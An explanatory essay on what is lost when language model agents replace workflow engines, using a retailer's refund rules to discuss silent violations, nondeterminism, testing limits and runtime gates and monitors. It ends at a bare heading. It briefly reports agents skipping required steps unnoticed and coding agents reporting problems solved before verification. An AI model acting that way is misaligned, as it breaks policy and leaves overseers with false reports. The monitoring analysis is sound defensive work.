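# What is lost when deterministic workflow rules are replaced by language model agents

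## Workflow engines, language model agents, and a refund process used as an example

A workflow engine is software that runs a business process from an explicit model of its steps, branches and conditions. Companies have used such engines since the 1990s to handle refunds, loans, insurance claims and account changes. A language model agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses the next action and carries it out through software functions called tools. Some companies now give agents work that engines used to do, along with the business rules for that work. A rule such as "no refund before an identity check" is part of the program in an engine, so no case can bypass it, while in an agent it is often a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model usually follows.

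### A refund process and its five rules

Take a retailer that sells online. When a customer asks for money back, a clerk opens a case, finds the order, checks that the person asking is the customer, and settles how much to refund. A large refund needs a second person's signature. Then the payment goes out, the clerk closes the case and the customer gets a message. Five rules apply to every case:

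- R1: Identity verification comes before any refund.
- R2: Total refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid.
- R3: A refund above $500 needs approval by someone other than the requester.
- R4: A retried request never pays twice.
- R5: Every closed case gets a notice within 24 hours.

The requester in R3 is whoever enters the refund into the retailer's system, a clerk to begin with and later perhaps an agent.

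An invariant is a condition that must hold in every run of a process, whatever the input. R2 is a *state rule*, an invariant about recorded data. An auditor can check it at any moment by adding up the refunds on an order. R1 is an *order rule*, an invariant about sequence. Refund totals can't show whether it was followed, because they are the same whether the identity check came before the payment or an hour after. R5 is an *obligation*, a rule that something must happen. It is broken by inaction, in this case when 24 hours pass without a message.

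R3 combines a rule about sequence, that approval must come before payment, with two conditions on data, the $500 threshold and the requirement of two different names. R4 also sounds like a rule about sequence, since it forbids a second payment after the first. But it becomes a state rule once every request carries an identifier, because then no two payments in the records may have the same one. If the customer's second email opens a new request with a new number, R4 won't catch the duplicate payment. R2 may not catch it either, because a $40 refund paid twice on a $100 order comes to only $80.

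R3 also has a gap. As worded, it applies to each refund separately, so two refunds of $300 on one order need no second signature. The retailer may or may not intend this. Any coded version of R3 will either add together refunds on the same order or treat them separately, but a written instruction can leave this ambiguous for years.

### How an engine runs a case

The *Terminology & Glossary* (1999) of the Workflow Management Coalition, an industry body, describes workflow as automation in which documents, information or tasks pass between participants "according to a set of procedural rules". A workflow engine interprets those rules and moves each case along. The rules are usually written in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a flowchart-like standard precise enough for software to execute. The Object Management Group, a standards body, maintains BPMN and published version 2.0.2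 as *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014).

Red Hat's documentation for its Process Automation Manager lists the main kinds of node in a BPMN diagram: events (something happens), activities (someone or something does a piece of work) and gateways (the path branches or merges). When the clerk starts a refund, the engine creates a process instance, which is a running copy of the diagram for this customer, and attaches variables such as the order number, the amount and the clerk's name. Tasks read and write these variables. A task can call another program, run a short script or show a person a form. At a gateway, the engine evaluates an expression over the variables and follows the matching path, so an amount above 500 leads to the approval task and any other amount leads straight to payment. Camunda, a workflow engine vendor, warns modellers in its *BPMN 2.0 Symbol Reference* that a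 gateway is not a task. The gateway only reads the facts, so an earlier step has to establish them.

While a case waits for a person's approval, the engine stores its state in a database, as Camunda's *Process Engine Concepts* explains, so a server restart doesn't lose it. A background component, which Camunda's *User Guide* calls the "job executor", fires timers when they fall due, and the process diagram specifies what happens next, such as a reminder or a transfer of the task to a manager. One type of gateway chooses a branch based on which event comes first, the approver's answer or the end of the second day.

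According to Camunda's *Glossary*, a worker program picks up each job, and the case cannot advance until the worker completes it. If the worker keeps failing until the retries run out, the engine stops the case and raises an "incident". If the worker does not respond before a timeout, the job becomes available to other workers. R4 exists because a worker can send the money and crash before it reports back, and the next worker will send the money again. Red Hat's engine can treat each step as a transaction and restore the case's variables if the step does not complete, but this does not reverse a bank transfer.

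The engine can also keep a log of every current and past state of every case, including finished ones. An auditor can then check whether R1 held last March by looking up the order of the steps.

### Where the rules live

The retailer's rules are spread across several places. The structure of the diagram enforces R1, because every path to the payment task runs through the verification task. The workflow may contain no explicit rule against refunds to unverified people, but it has no path that would allow one. The Workflow Management Coalition notes that the complete set of states in a process definition determines everything its instances can do.

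The threshold in R3 usually sits in a decision table, where each row is a rule that maps input values to an output. Camunda's *Choosing the DMN hit policy* explains how tables in DMN (Decision Model and Notation, a companion standard to BPMN) handle overlapping rules. Under the "unique" policy, only one row may match any given input, and overlapping rows make the logic invalid. This policy also makes it easier to see whether the rows cover every possible input. Camunda's example table returns the groups that may review an order, and the engine can use this output to route the task or set access rights. For R3, the engine also has to keep the approval task away from the person named in the requester variable.

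R2 and R4 belong in the database. A constraint on the order record can reject any write that would push the refunded total above the amount paid, and a uniqueness constraint can reject a second payment with the same request identifier, whichever program attempts the write. A gateway is poorly suited to enforcing these rules because it tests the values attached to its own case. If two cases are open on the same order at the same time, both can start from $100 paid and nothing refunded, and each can pay out $100. The Workflow Management Coalition's glossary uses the term "application data" for records that the engine generally never accesses, and rules about such data have to be enforced where the data is stored.

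Access rights enforce other rules. Clerks may have permission only to submit a case to the engine, which then calls the payment service. Camunda ships separate web applications for managing users and authorizations and for showing staff their task forms. The forms also enforce rules. If the refund screen lists the items in the order and caps the amount at the price, a clerk cannot enter a forbidden figure, and that rule may well be written down nowhere else. An agent that calls the underlying function directly bypasses the form, so the cap does not apply to it.

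| Rule | Kind | Usual place in an engine-based system |
|---|---|---|
| R1, identity before refund | Order rule | Process model: every path to payment passes through verification |
| R2, refunds within amount paid | State rule | Database constraint on the order's refund total |
| R3, second approval above $500 | Order rule and state rule | Decision table, approval task, access rights |
| R4, no double payment on retry | State rule, given request identifiers | Uniqueness constraint on payments |
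| R5, notice within 24 hours | Obligation | Notice task after closing, with a timer and escalation |

R5 is the weakest of the five, even in a workflow engine. If the mail server is down for two days, the notice will be late in any engine, and the timer only ensures that a member of staff finds out.

### Why companies replace engines

Workflow engines handle unforeseen cases poorly. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes classical process automation as a closed world, in which designers must foresee every deviation and draw a path for it. A case that nobody foresaw ends in an error and an escalation. Suppose a customer writes that her late husband ordered a $620 camera, that the card he paid with no longer exists, and that she would like to keep the lens and return the rest for store credit. The workflow diagram has no branch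 for this request, and the automated steps cannot use her letter because their scripts expect an order number and a reason code.

The retailer could add a branch, but someone would have to model it, test it against the existing ones and maintain it, for a situation that may come up twice a year. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for this sort of work: rule sets so intricate that updates become costly or error-prone, tasks that depend on free text, and decisions with many exceptions, such as refund approval. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the models, but the guide also says that a deterministic solution may be enough if a use case does not clearly meet these criteria.

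Fournier and Limonad, who work at IBM, point out that a workflow engine typically handles a few common variants of a process, while staff handle the many rare ones by hand, outside the engine. Staff also develop workarounds, deliberate departures from the official process that let them get the job done. A clerk who cannot reach an approver may enter a $700 refund as two of $350, and the log will show two payments that appear to follow the rules. An engine's rules apply only to what passes through it, which limits what they can guarantee. A fair comparison therefore sets the agent against the engine plus the manual handling and workarounds that accompany it.

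### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and written instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the cycle that connects them, which for a refund looks like this:

1. The retailer's application sends the model a prompt with the instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either a reply or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function with named arguments, such as `issue_refund` with order 1182 and amount 60.
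3. The application runs the function.
4. The application sends the earlier text back to the model with the result added.
5. The model returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or it returns a final answer.

This cycle is called the *agent loop*. Camunda treats it as the defining feature of an agent, so a single model call at a fixed point in a process, with no choice of tools, does not qualify.

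For the five rules, the important step is when the application runs the function. The model has no direct access to the payment system. It produces a request that ordinary code executes, so that code could also refuse it. A minimal application refuses very little. OpenAI's strict mode guarantees that a call fits the declared format, so the amount is a number and the order is a string, but a request to refund an unverified stranger also fits the format. Developers can prevent some mistakes by having code fill in values it already has. If the application has the order number, OpenAI advises offering a `submit_refund` function with no order field, so the model cannot name the wrong order.

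In the basic version of this design, the business rules go into the agent's instructions. OpenAI suggests starting from existing operating procedures and policy documents, and having a model convert them into a numbered list. The retailer's policy manual probably includes R1 and R3, but is much less likely to include the uniqueness constraint that a database administrator added years ago or the cap on a form field.

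### Three degrees of replacement

"Replacing the workflow with AI" can mean different things. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) separates executing an activity from orchestrating the process, and allows a person, a rule-based system or an agent in either role. In the refund process, the phrase could mean that a model works inside one step, chooses branches, or controls the whole process.

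When a language model works inside one step, code keeps the control flow, meaning it still decides which step comes next. The engine might call the model to read the customer's email and return an order number, an amount and a reason. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of labour in such a system: the BPMN model determines when an activity runs, and the agent determines how. R1 to R5 stay where they were. The language model can still introduce errors into the data. If it reads $540 as $450, the gateway for R3 will apply the rule correctly to the wrong amount and skip the approval. In the paper's design, a single step can also contain a full agent with its own tools. If one of those tools issues refunds, the engine has no control over refunds the agent makes inside that step.

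How a workflow uses the model's output matters as much. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates for the automation platform n8n, distinguishes workflows in which the output directly triggers an outside action, those in which a person approves it first, and those in which the model only drafts or summarises. In a refund workflow, changing one node in the diagram can mean that an email is sent instead of saved as a draft.

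Most companies with agents in production were still near this end of the range in late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found structured workflows, with the sequence of tasks set in advance, in 16 of 20 case studies. In one, the agent always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Most related research also assigns agents to tasks within a process, according to *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a manifesto by researchers who want agents to have a larger role. The manifesto lists decisions that violate compliance rules among the risks of more autonomy.

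When a model chooses branches, it makes the decisions at the gateways. People have still drawn the paths, so R1 is still guaranteed as long as verification comes before the branch. R3 is no longer guaranteed, because the model now decides whether a $540 refund goes to an approver. The software can check that the model's answer names an existing path, as IBM's process harness does, but this check doesn't enforce R3 because the path that skips approval also exists.

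A model that controls the whole process has no diagram to follow. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths orchestrate models and tools, from agents, in which models direct their own processes and tool use. The retailer's agent would get functions to find an order, verify identity, request approval, issue a refund, close a case and send a notice, and it could call them in any order or leave some out. R2 and R4 may survive if the old database constraints happen to still apply to the refund function. The diagram enforced R1 and most of R3, and its timers backed up R5. Without the diagram, those rules depend on the model following its instructions, unless someone builds a new check outside the model.

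Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, writes in *The Control Layers of AI* that Salesforce agents at one company skipped customer surveys at random, and nobody noticed for weeks. He recommends nesting the designs, with a deterministic workflow on the outside, a model making judgement calls within it, and deterministic tools inside that. In Camunda's version, the agent may run the activities in one marked-off part of a BPMN diagram in any order, repeat them or skip them, while the engine runs the rest. What the engine enforces for the retailer depends on where the boundary of the agent's part is drawn. If verification comes before that part, and approval and payment come after it, the engine still enforces R1 and R3 whatever the agent does in between. If the refund function is inside the agent's part, the engine enforces neither the approval nor the order in which the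 agent asks for it.

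## Theory: what a coded rule guarantees and a written instruction does not

A coded rule holds in every run that reaches it. If the retailer's refund function starts by testing whether the customer has passed an identity check, it won't issue a refund without one, whatever the customer writes. An instruction in a prompt only makes compliance likely. A good model instructed to "verify identity before any refund" will nearly always do so, but if it doesn't, nothing in the software stops the refund. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Developers can attach commands to fixed points in the agent's work, and these run every time, regardless of the model's output.

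A coded rule guarantees compliance only in the runs that reach it. If a second function also moves money, the check in the first doesn't cover it, just as the approval step doesn't catch the clerk who splits a $700 refund. When a run does reach the rule, the rule prevents the violation. If an agent breaks a written instruction, the company has to find out afterwards, which can be hard when the bank accepts the payment and the customer is unlikely to complain. In the airline tasks of *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), no tool returned an error when an agent broke policy, so an operator had no signal to retry on. A forbidden change that succeeds without an error or other signal is called a *silent violation*.

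### What 99.9% compliance amounts to

Suppose an agent follows each of the five rules with probability 0.999, and violations of different rules are independent. The chance that a case breaks none of them is 0.999^5, or about 0.99501. About 499 of every 100,000 cases would then contain a violation, and the chance of handling 1,000 cases in a row without one would be under 1%. The 0.999 is an assumption, and the calculation treats every rule as relevant to every case, although R3 concerns only refunds above $500.

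The number of cases with a violation does not depend much on whether the five rules fail independently. The 500 expected violations would fall in 100 cases if the rules always failed together and in 500 if they never did. Whether the cases fail independently matters more. If they did, the number of bad cases per 100,000 would nearly always be between 430 and 570, and a manager could budget for that. But the same model reads every email under the same instructions, so wording that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. The retailer might see almost no violations for months and then 3,000 in a week because a partner's new email template has "identity confirmed" in the footer. A fraudster who finds such wording can use it deliberately, and the 99.9% average offers no protection against that.

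Coding agents show this bunching. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If it had had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 0.5% of them five times out of five. The measured share was 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

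Errors also cluster within a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, a task that needs no planning. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. Larger models were no less prone to this. The planted mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer, so this source of dependence between errors may matter less for current agents.

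### Checking before deployment

An engineer can check a workflow before any customer uses it. To check R1 in a diagram without parallel branches, the engineer deletes the arrow that customers follow after passing the identity check, then looks for any remaining path from the start to payment. If there is none, R1 holds in every case the engine will run on that diagram, including requests nobody anticipated.

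A more general test looks for errors in the flow itself. Researchers translate the diagram into a workflow net, a mathematical model in which tokens mark how far a case has got and each step consumes some tokens and produces others. van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, set out the classic conditions for a *sound* net:

- From every state that a case can reach, it can still reach the end.
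- When a case reaches the end, no unfinished work remains elsewhere in the net.
- Every step can occur in at least one possible case.

If the refund diagram sends each case either to an approver or straight to payment, but a later junction waits for both branches, every case gets stuck at that junction. A soundness check finds this fault without using any information about refunds.

For the same reason, the check cannot find a missing business rule. A workflow that pays an hour before verifying identity can still be sound. Basic workflow nets also leave out data, so the $500 threshold and the two different names in R3 need separate checks.

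How hard it is to check soundness depends on what the diagram may contain. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (2022) that the classical problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net. The check takes polynomial time for free-choice nets, a restricted class that covers diagrams with only simple exclusive and parallel gateways. If diagrams may include cancellation, such as a customer's withdrawal that wipes out work in progress on other branches, no algorithm can settle soundness for all of them. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) extended that result to the last standard variant that remained open. Tools can still find many errors in these diagrams, but they cannot always determine whether a diagram is sound.

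An agent has no comparable diagram to search. Its next action depends on the whole text of the conversation and on billions of numerical weights, and engineers have no method for proving from those weights that payment will never come before verification. They can prove properties of the code around the model, but to check the model's own choices they have to run tests and count violations.

If the agent's true violation rate is p, the chance that it handles 3,000 test cases without a violation is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.001. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who had seen no adverse events. Under this shortcut, now known as the "rule of three", the 95% upper limit on the rate after zero events in n trials is 3/n, provided n is above 30. So 3,000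 clean tests only put the upper limit on the violation rate at about 0.1%, which still allows 100 violations in 100,000 cases. A limit of one in a million would take three million clean tests.

That figure assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real cases, but a fraudster's emails won't resemble the tests. It also assumes that every test exercises the rule. If only 150 of the 3,000 refunds exceed $500, the limit for R3 is 3/150, or 2%. The formula can also overstate the risk, and according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the overstatement compounds when analysts combine several such limits. Adding up five limits of 0.1% would give a combined limit of 0.5%. The retailer would get a lower limit by counting a test as clean only if the agent broke none of the five rules, and then applying the formula once.

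### How small variations spread

A workflow engine takes the same path whenever it receives the same data. Language models often don't, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at this setting and got 80 different texts. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

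The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can slightly change the sum. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the order of additions depends on how many are grouped. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that server load alone changed one system's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

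Engineers can remove this variation. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) described deterministic operation as largely confined to debugging and verification, and suggested its overhead as the reason. By November, Xin and colleagues had cut the delay per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The output stays identical only while the model, deployment and settings stay the same. Most companies don't yet have even this limited reproducibility, because the serving systems in current use don't provide it in practice, according to *BlockLock* (2026).

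In an agent, a different word early on can change everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier output before choosing the next action. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then developed into different strategies. Even at temperature zero, the share of tasks one agent solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten runs. In the refund process, the model might summarise a complaint as "arrived damaged" in one run and so refund the shipping cost as well, but summarise the same complaint as "customer unhappy with condition" in another and so ask for the item back.

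Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose allowing such differences but controlling which ones reach the official record. Before the run, the company lists the properties that later steps depend on, such as the order number, the amount and the approvals. Two results count as equivalent if they agree on those properties, even if their wording differs. A check at the end of the variable part then accepts or rejects the result. This check has to come before any irreversible action, such as sending money.

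Even a well-placed check can allow more than one outcome. Two customers with the same broken lamp might get $40 and $25 without either payment breaking any of the five rules. An engine with a coded formula would have paid both the same amount.

### Identical answers can be wrong

Making a model deterministic would not make it obey R1. If a deterministic model skips the identity check in one conversation, it will skip it every time that conversation recurs. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) measures task success separately from reproducibility because "a run can be deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible". Tools can also be consistent but wrong. The correctness measure in *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a score of zero to a tool that always returns the same false answer.

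A coded rule can also be wrong every time it runs. If someone types 5000 instead of 500 into the retailer's decision table, every refund between those amounts goes out without a second signature. An agent that had the right figure in its prompt and followed it 99.9% of the time would make far fewer mistakes. Faulty process models are common. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 process models in which at least 10% contained errors. The rate was 20.9% among the 604 models in a reference collection from the software company SAP. Some of SAP's models treated a job application and the vacancy as the same thing, and got stuck when two people applied for the same post.

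Determinism lets a reviewer replay and inspect a decision, as *MasterControl Seventeen Every Time* (2026) argues about data analysis, though the policy behind the decision may still be a bad one. A typing error in a refund table sits in one cell, where a reviewer can spot it, and a single query finds every refund it let through. When a model makes a mistake, there is no equivalent cell to check. Giving the model exact tools does not help much. If one function calculates refunds with shipping and another without, both can be correct, and the amount still depends on which one the model picks.

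### Audit, second signatures and later changes

In a workflow engine, a finished case is evidence that the mandatory steps ran, because the engine doesn't let a case continue without them. If an application logs an agent's tool calls, an auditor can search the log for refunds made without an identity check, but someone has to run that search and can't rely on the agent's own account instead. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the familiar faults of coding agents, reporting a problem as solved before the verifier has run. If the agent fails to send the notice in R5, the log has no entry for the missed step, so the omission can only be detected with a timer outside the agent.

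Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents are harder to audit for compliance when they take a different route each time. They also keep rule violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a good average. Using another model as the auditor has the same problem, because it can return different verdicts on the same run. Nobody could then verify the audit log, so *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) requires the policy check to be deterministic.

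R3 relies on a second person. Access rights can guarantee that two different accounts signed, but not that the approver read the request. When models fill both roles, the second signature may not be an independent check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more frequent among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models are more similar.

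For R3 the difference could be large. Suppose one in 1,000 refunds the first model proposes is wrong, and the second model misses one in 100 of those errors. If their errors are independent, one in 100,000 proposed refunds is wrong and still gets through. If the second model misses half of the first one's errors because both misread the same emails, the rate is one in 2,000.

Changes to the rules are also harder to contain in a prompt. Raising the threshold in R3 to $750 changes one cell in the engine's decision table, and a reviewer can see that nothing else changed. The model reads a prompt as a whole, so the same edit there could affect how it follows other rules. Qi and colleagues argue that, past a certain number, rules compete for the model's attention, so a new paragraph about gift cards could weaken compliance with an old one about identity. A new model version can also change the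 agent's behaviour, even if the retailer edits nothing. Mandl and colleagues therefore recommend fixing and recording the prompt, model version, inference settings and any tool permissions for each run. The 3,000 clean tests apply to only one such combination, so the retailer has to restart the count after any change.

### Is it a category error to let a model run the process?

These differences lead Qi and colleagues to the sweeping conclusion that letting an agent decide its own next step is a category error. They divide the work in a process into two kinds. Looping, branching and sequencing must happen exactly as specified, and programming languages already do this perfectly. Summarising a text or making a judgement call has no single correct output, and models are good at it. An agent that controls its own steps relies on a model for the first kind of work, even though the model samples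 its answers from a probability distribution. In their example, the task is to fetch and summarise eight web pages. A model in charge may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early, while a three-line loop visits all eight. Better prompts and stronger models make such slips rarer, but Qi and colleagues argue that they can never guarantee that none occur.

R1 has no guarantee when a model carries it out, because nobody can show that the model verifies identity for every possible input. This is true even on a fully deterministic server, so sampling is not the reason the guarantee is missing. With the coded rule, a short argument shows that identity is verified in every case.

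The paper also argues that errors compound until a long enough task fails. This is true but has little bearing on short processes. Sinha and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and calculate that a model then completes a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. It has even odds of finishing 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps of the adding task in one turn. A refund takes perhaps eight steps, so an agent without a guarantee may still be reliable enough for many jobs. Whether it is reliable enough for R1 depends on how much a wrong refund costs.

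The argument for putting rules in code does not establish that the control flow must be in code too. According to Qi and colleagues, a rule is enforced only if nobody relies on the model to keep it. A refund function that rejects unverified customers meets this condition and leaves the model free to choose the order of everything else. Some branches also require judgement, such as deciding whether the widow's letter about the camera is a return, a complaint or both. Qi and colleagues' own design lets a program query the model for the next stage and branch on the answer. The code then guarantees that the chosen stage exists, but the model may still choose the wrong one. They also concede that putting an agent in charge may suit open-ended work without a known structure.

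Its experiments measured task success, not compliance with business rules. With the loop in code, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. But the comparison is between a purpose-built system and leaderboard entries, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the loop.

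*The Flowchart Is Dead*, a post by Leslie Joseph that the research firm Forrester published in March 2026, makes the opposing case. Joseph describes earlier "agentic" products as flowcharts with models embedded in them, a sensible design while models reasoned poorly and could not correct themselves. Newer models plan, use tools and recover from errors, partly because developers now train them on whole tasks and reward correct outcomes. Companies therefore have less need to build the reasoning for a process into a flowchart. Joseph adds that flowcharts also controlled what could happen and in what order, so companies that drop them have to separate governance from execution and apply it through independent policy enforcement and oversight at runtime.

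The first half of this case holds for planning, since a model can now handle the widow's request without a flowchart branch drawn for it. But training on outcomes is a poor way to teach order rules, because a correct refund total does not show whether the agent followed R1. Joseph notes that autonomy has advanced furthest in work with verifiable outputs, such as coding, and that flowchart designs still dominate in finance operations, supply chains and customer service. Refunds belong to the second group. Joseph also welcomes files such as AGENTS.md, where companies write down process knowledge for the agent. A rule in such a file is still only an instruction unless something outside the model enforces it.

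The second half, on governance, is more convincing, and it is compatible with what remains of the category-error argument. R1 to R4 need code that enforces them whatever the model does, but that code need not be a flowchart. Joseph does not discuss what the separation requires of a company that already has a flowchart. The retailer's diagram enforced R1 only through its shape. An independent control enforces only the rules it contains, so someone has to notice R1 and write it down before the retailer removes the diagram.

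## Theory: what an outside check can enforce

Suppose the retailer has written R1 down and wants code outside the model to enforce it. The simplest option is a *gate*, a deterministic check that allows or rejects one proposed tool call before it runs. A *runtime monitor* follows the events of a whole run and intervenes when the next one would break a rule. Long before language models existed, security researchers worked out what such checks can enforce on untrusted programs. Their results also apply to agents because the proofs don't depend on how the program chooses its actions.

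### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write programs to reach files they had no right to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) based the defence on a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against the user's rights. It also checks the kind of use, so a right to read a file does not include a right to change it.

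Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It has to be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a check that a program can rewrite. It has to run on every attempt, even those of the operating system, a condition now known as *complete mediation*. It also has to be small enough for people to analyse and test. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, which Anderson thought made them almost impossible to validate.

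A gate in front of `issue_refund` can meet all three conditions. The agent can't edit the gate if it has no access to the server where the gate runs, and every refund passes through the gate if nothing else can reach the payment service. The code might be thirty lines long, which a reviewer can read in a morning without knowing anything about the model.

Anderson also complained that on most systems a service function could not identify its caller. This fault is easy to recreate with agents. If every tool call reaches the database under one shared account, the database can't distinguish a clerk's refund from the agent's, and R3 depends on the requester's identity.

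### Safety and liveness

What a monitor can enforce depends on whether a rule forbids or demands something. A *safety property* forbids something. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines it as a rule that any violating run breaks within a finite number of steps, after which nothing can repair the breach. R1, R2, R3 and R4 are all safety properties. For example, the history "case opened, order found, $60 paid" breaks R1 at the third event, and an identity check an hour later doesn't change that.

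A *liveness property* requires that something happen eventually. Any finite history can be continued in a way that satisfies it, so no record of events so far can prove a breach. "Every closed case gets a notice" would be a liveness property if it had no deadline, since the notice could still be sent later. The 24-hour deadline in R5 makes it a safety property, because a record showing no notice within 24 hours of closing proves a breach.

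### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors whose only power is to halt a program that is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce nothing but safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor receives the events of one run, so the rule has to be a condition on single runs.
2. The monitor does not know the future. If the history so far breaks the rule, it has to halt the run at once, even if the next event would have put things right.
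3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many events.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

The first step already excludes some things a company may care about. For example, a log of actual events can't show whether a customer would have received the same refund under a different name, because that run never took place. A monitor with records from many cases could detect that two customers with the same broken lamp got $40 and $25, but not whether their names caused the difference.

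For the rules that remain, Schneider uses a *security automaton*, which consists of a set of states and a list of the events allowed in each. R1 needs two states per case. The automaton starts in "unverified", where it allows everything except a refund, and a successful identity check moves it to "verified", where it also allows refunds. Before each tool call runs, the monitor checks whether the current state allows it. If so, the call runs and the state changes accordingly. If not, the monitor halts the run. This restores the guarantee that the shape of the retailer's diagram provided.

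Halting an agent over one premature refund is drastic. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) describes a milder arrangement, in which the system asks permission for each controllable action and tries something else if denied. A gate that returns an error to the agent works this way. According to Schneider, adding this option does not change which rules monitors can enforce. Several monitors running together enforce all of their rules, so the retailer can leave R2 and R4 in the database and put R1 and R3 in a gate.

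A monitor can't enforce R5, even though the rule's deadline makes it a safety property, because it can't stop time from passing the way it can refuse a refund. Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In one of their examples, a delivery must follow each request within three time units. If nothing is delivered, the rule still holds three ticks after the request, but the fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. The same argument applies to R5, with hourly ticks and a limit of 24.

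A monitor can enforce some rules with time limits. Another of the paper's examples bans logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing the login. The retailer could likewise block refunds for 24 hours after a customer changes bank details.

A gate can guarantee R5 only by enforcing a stricter rule. If it rejects every attempt to close a case until a notice has gone out, every closed case will have one. But this also prevents the agent from closing a case and writing to the customer an hour later, which R5 permits. And if the agent never sends the notice, the case stays open.

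### Monitors that hold back or add actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also drop single actions, insert actions, or do both (*edit automata*). A good monitor of any kind has to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it doesn't change the effect of runs that already obeyed the rule. A gate that rejects every refund is sound for R1 to R4 but not transparent.

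The main example is a market where anyone who takes apples has to pay for them, either before or after taking them. The edit automaton withholds whichever action comes first until the other arrives, then releases both together. The same method can enforce any rule on runs that end, provided the monitor can decide whether a history is legal. The monitor withholds all actions until the history becomes legal, then releases them.

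For runs that may never end, the 2005 paper shows that the trick works for what it calls *renewal properties*, rules that an endless run satisfies exactly when it passes through a legal state infinitely often. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties, but not "everything opened is eventually closed", because with several things open at different times there may never be a moment when all of them are closed. R5 without a deadline would have this problem if one monitor covered the whole retailer, because some closed case is always waiting for its notice. Giving each case its own monitor avoids the problem, as long as the cases don't depend on each other.

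Being able to drop or insert actions helps less with agents than the theorems suggest. To withhold an action, the monitor has to report to the agent that it has happened. If the monitor holds back a refund and reports success, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way. Ligatti and colleagues also analyse a stricter standard, under which the monitor has to pass each action of a lawful run before it considers the next. They recommend this standard for programs that need each action's result before they can continue. An agent loop is such a program, because the model reads each tool's output before choosing its next call. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties under the stricter standard, so the ability to drop or insert actions doesn't extend what a monitor can enforce.

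Other actions are entirely beyond the monitor's control. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email: a monitor can't pretend to send it, wait for the real reply and then decide that it should never have gone out. A bank transfer is just as hard to take back. A monitor also can't insert an action that requires a secret it doesn't hold. For R3, it could open an approval request on the agent's behalf but could not supply the approver's signature.

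### A timer for R5

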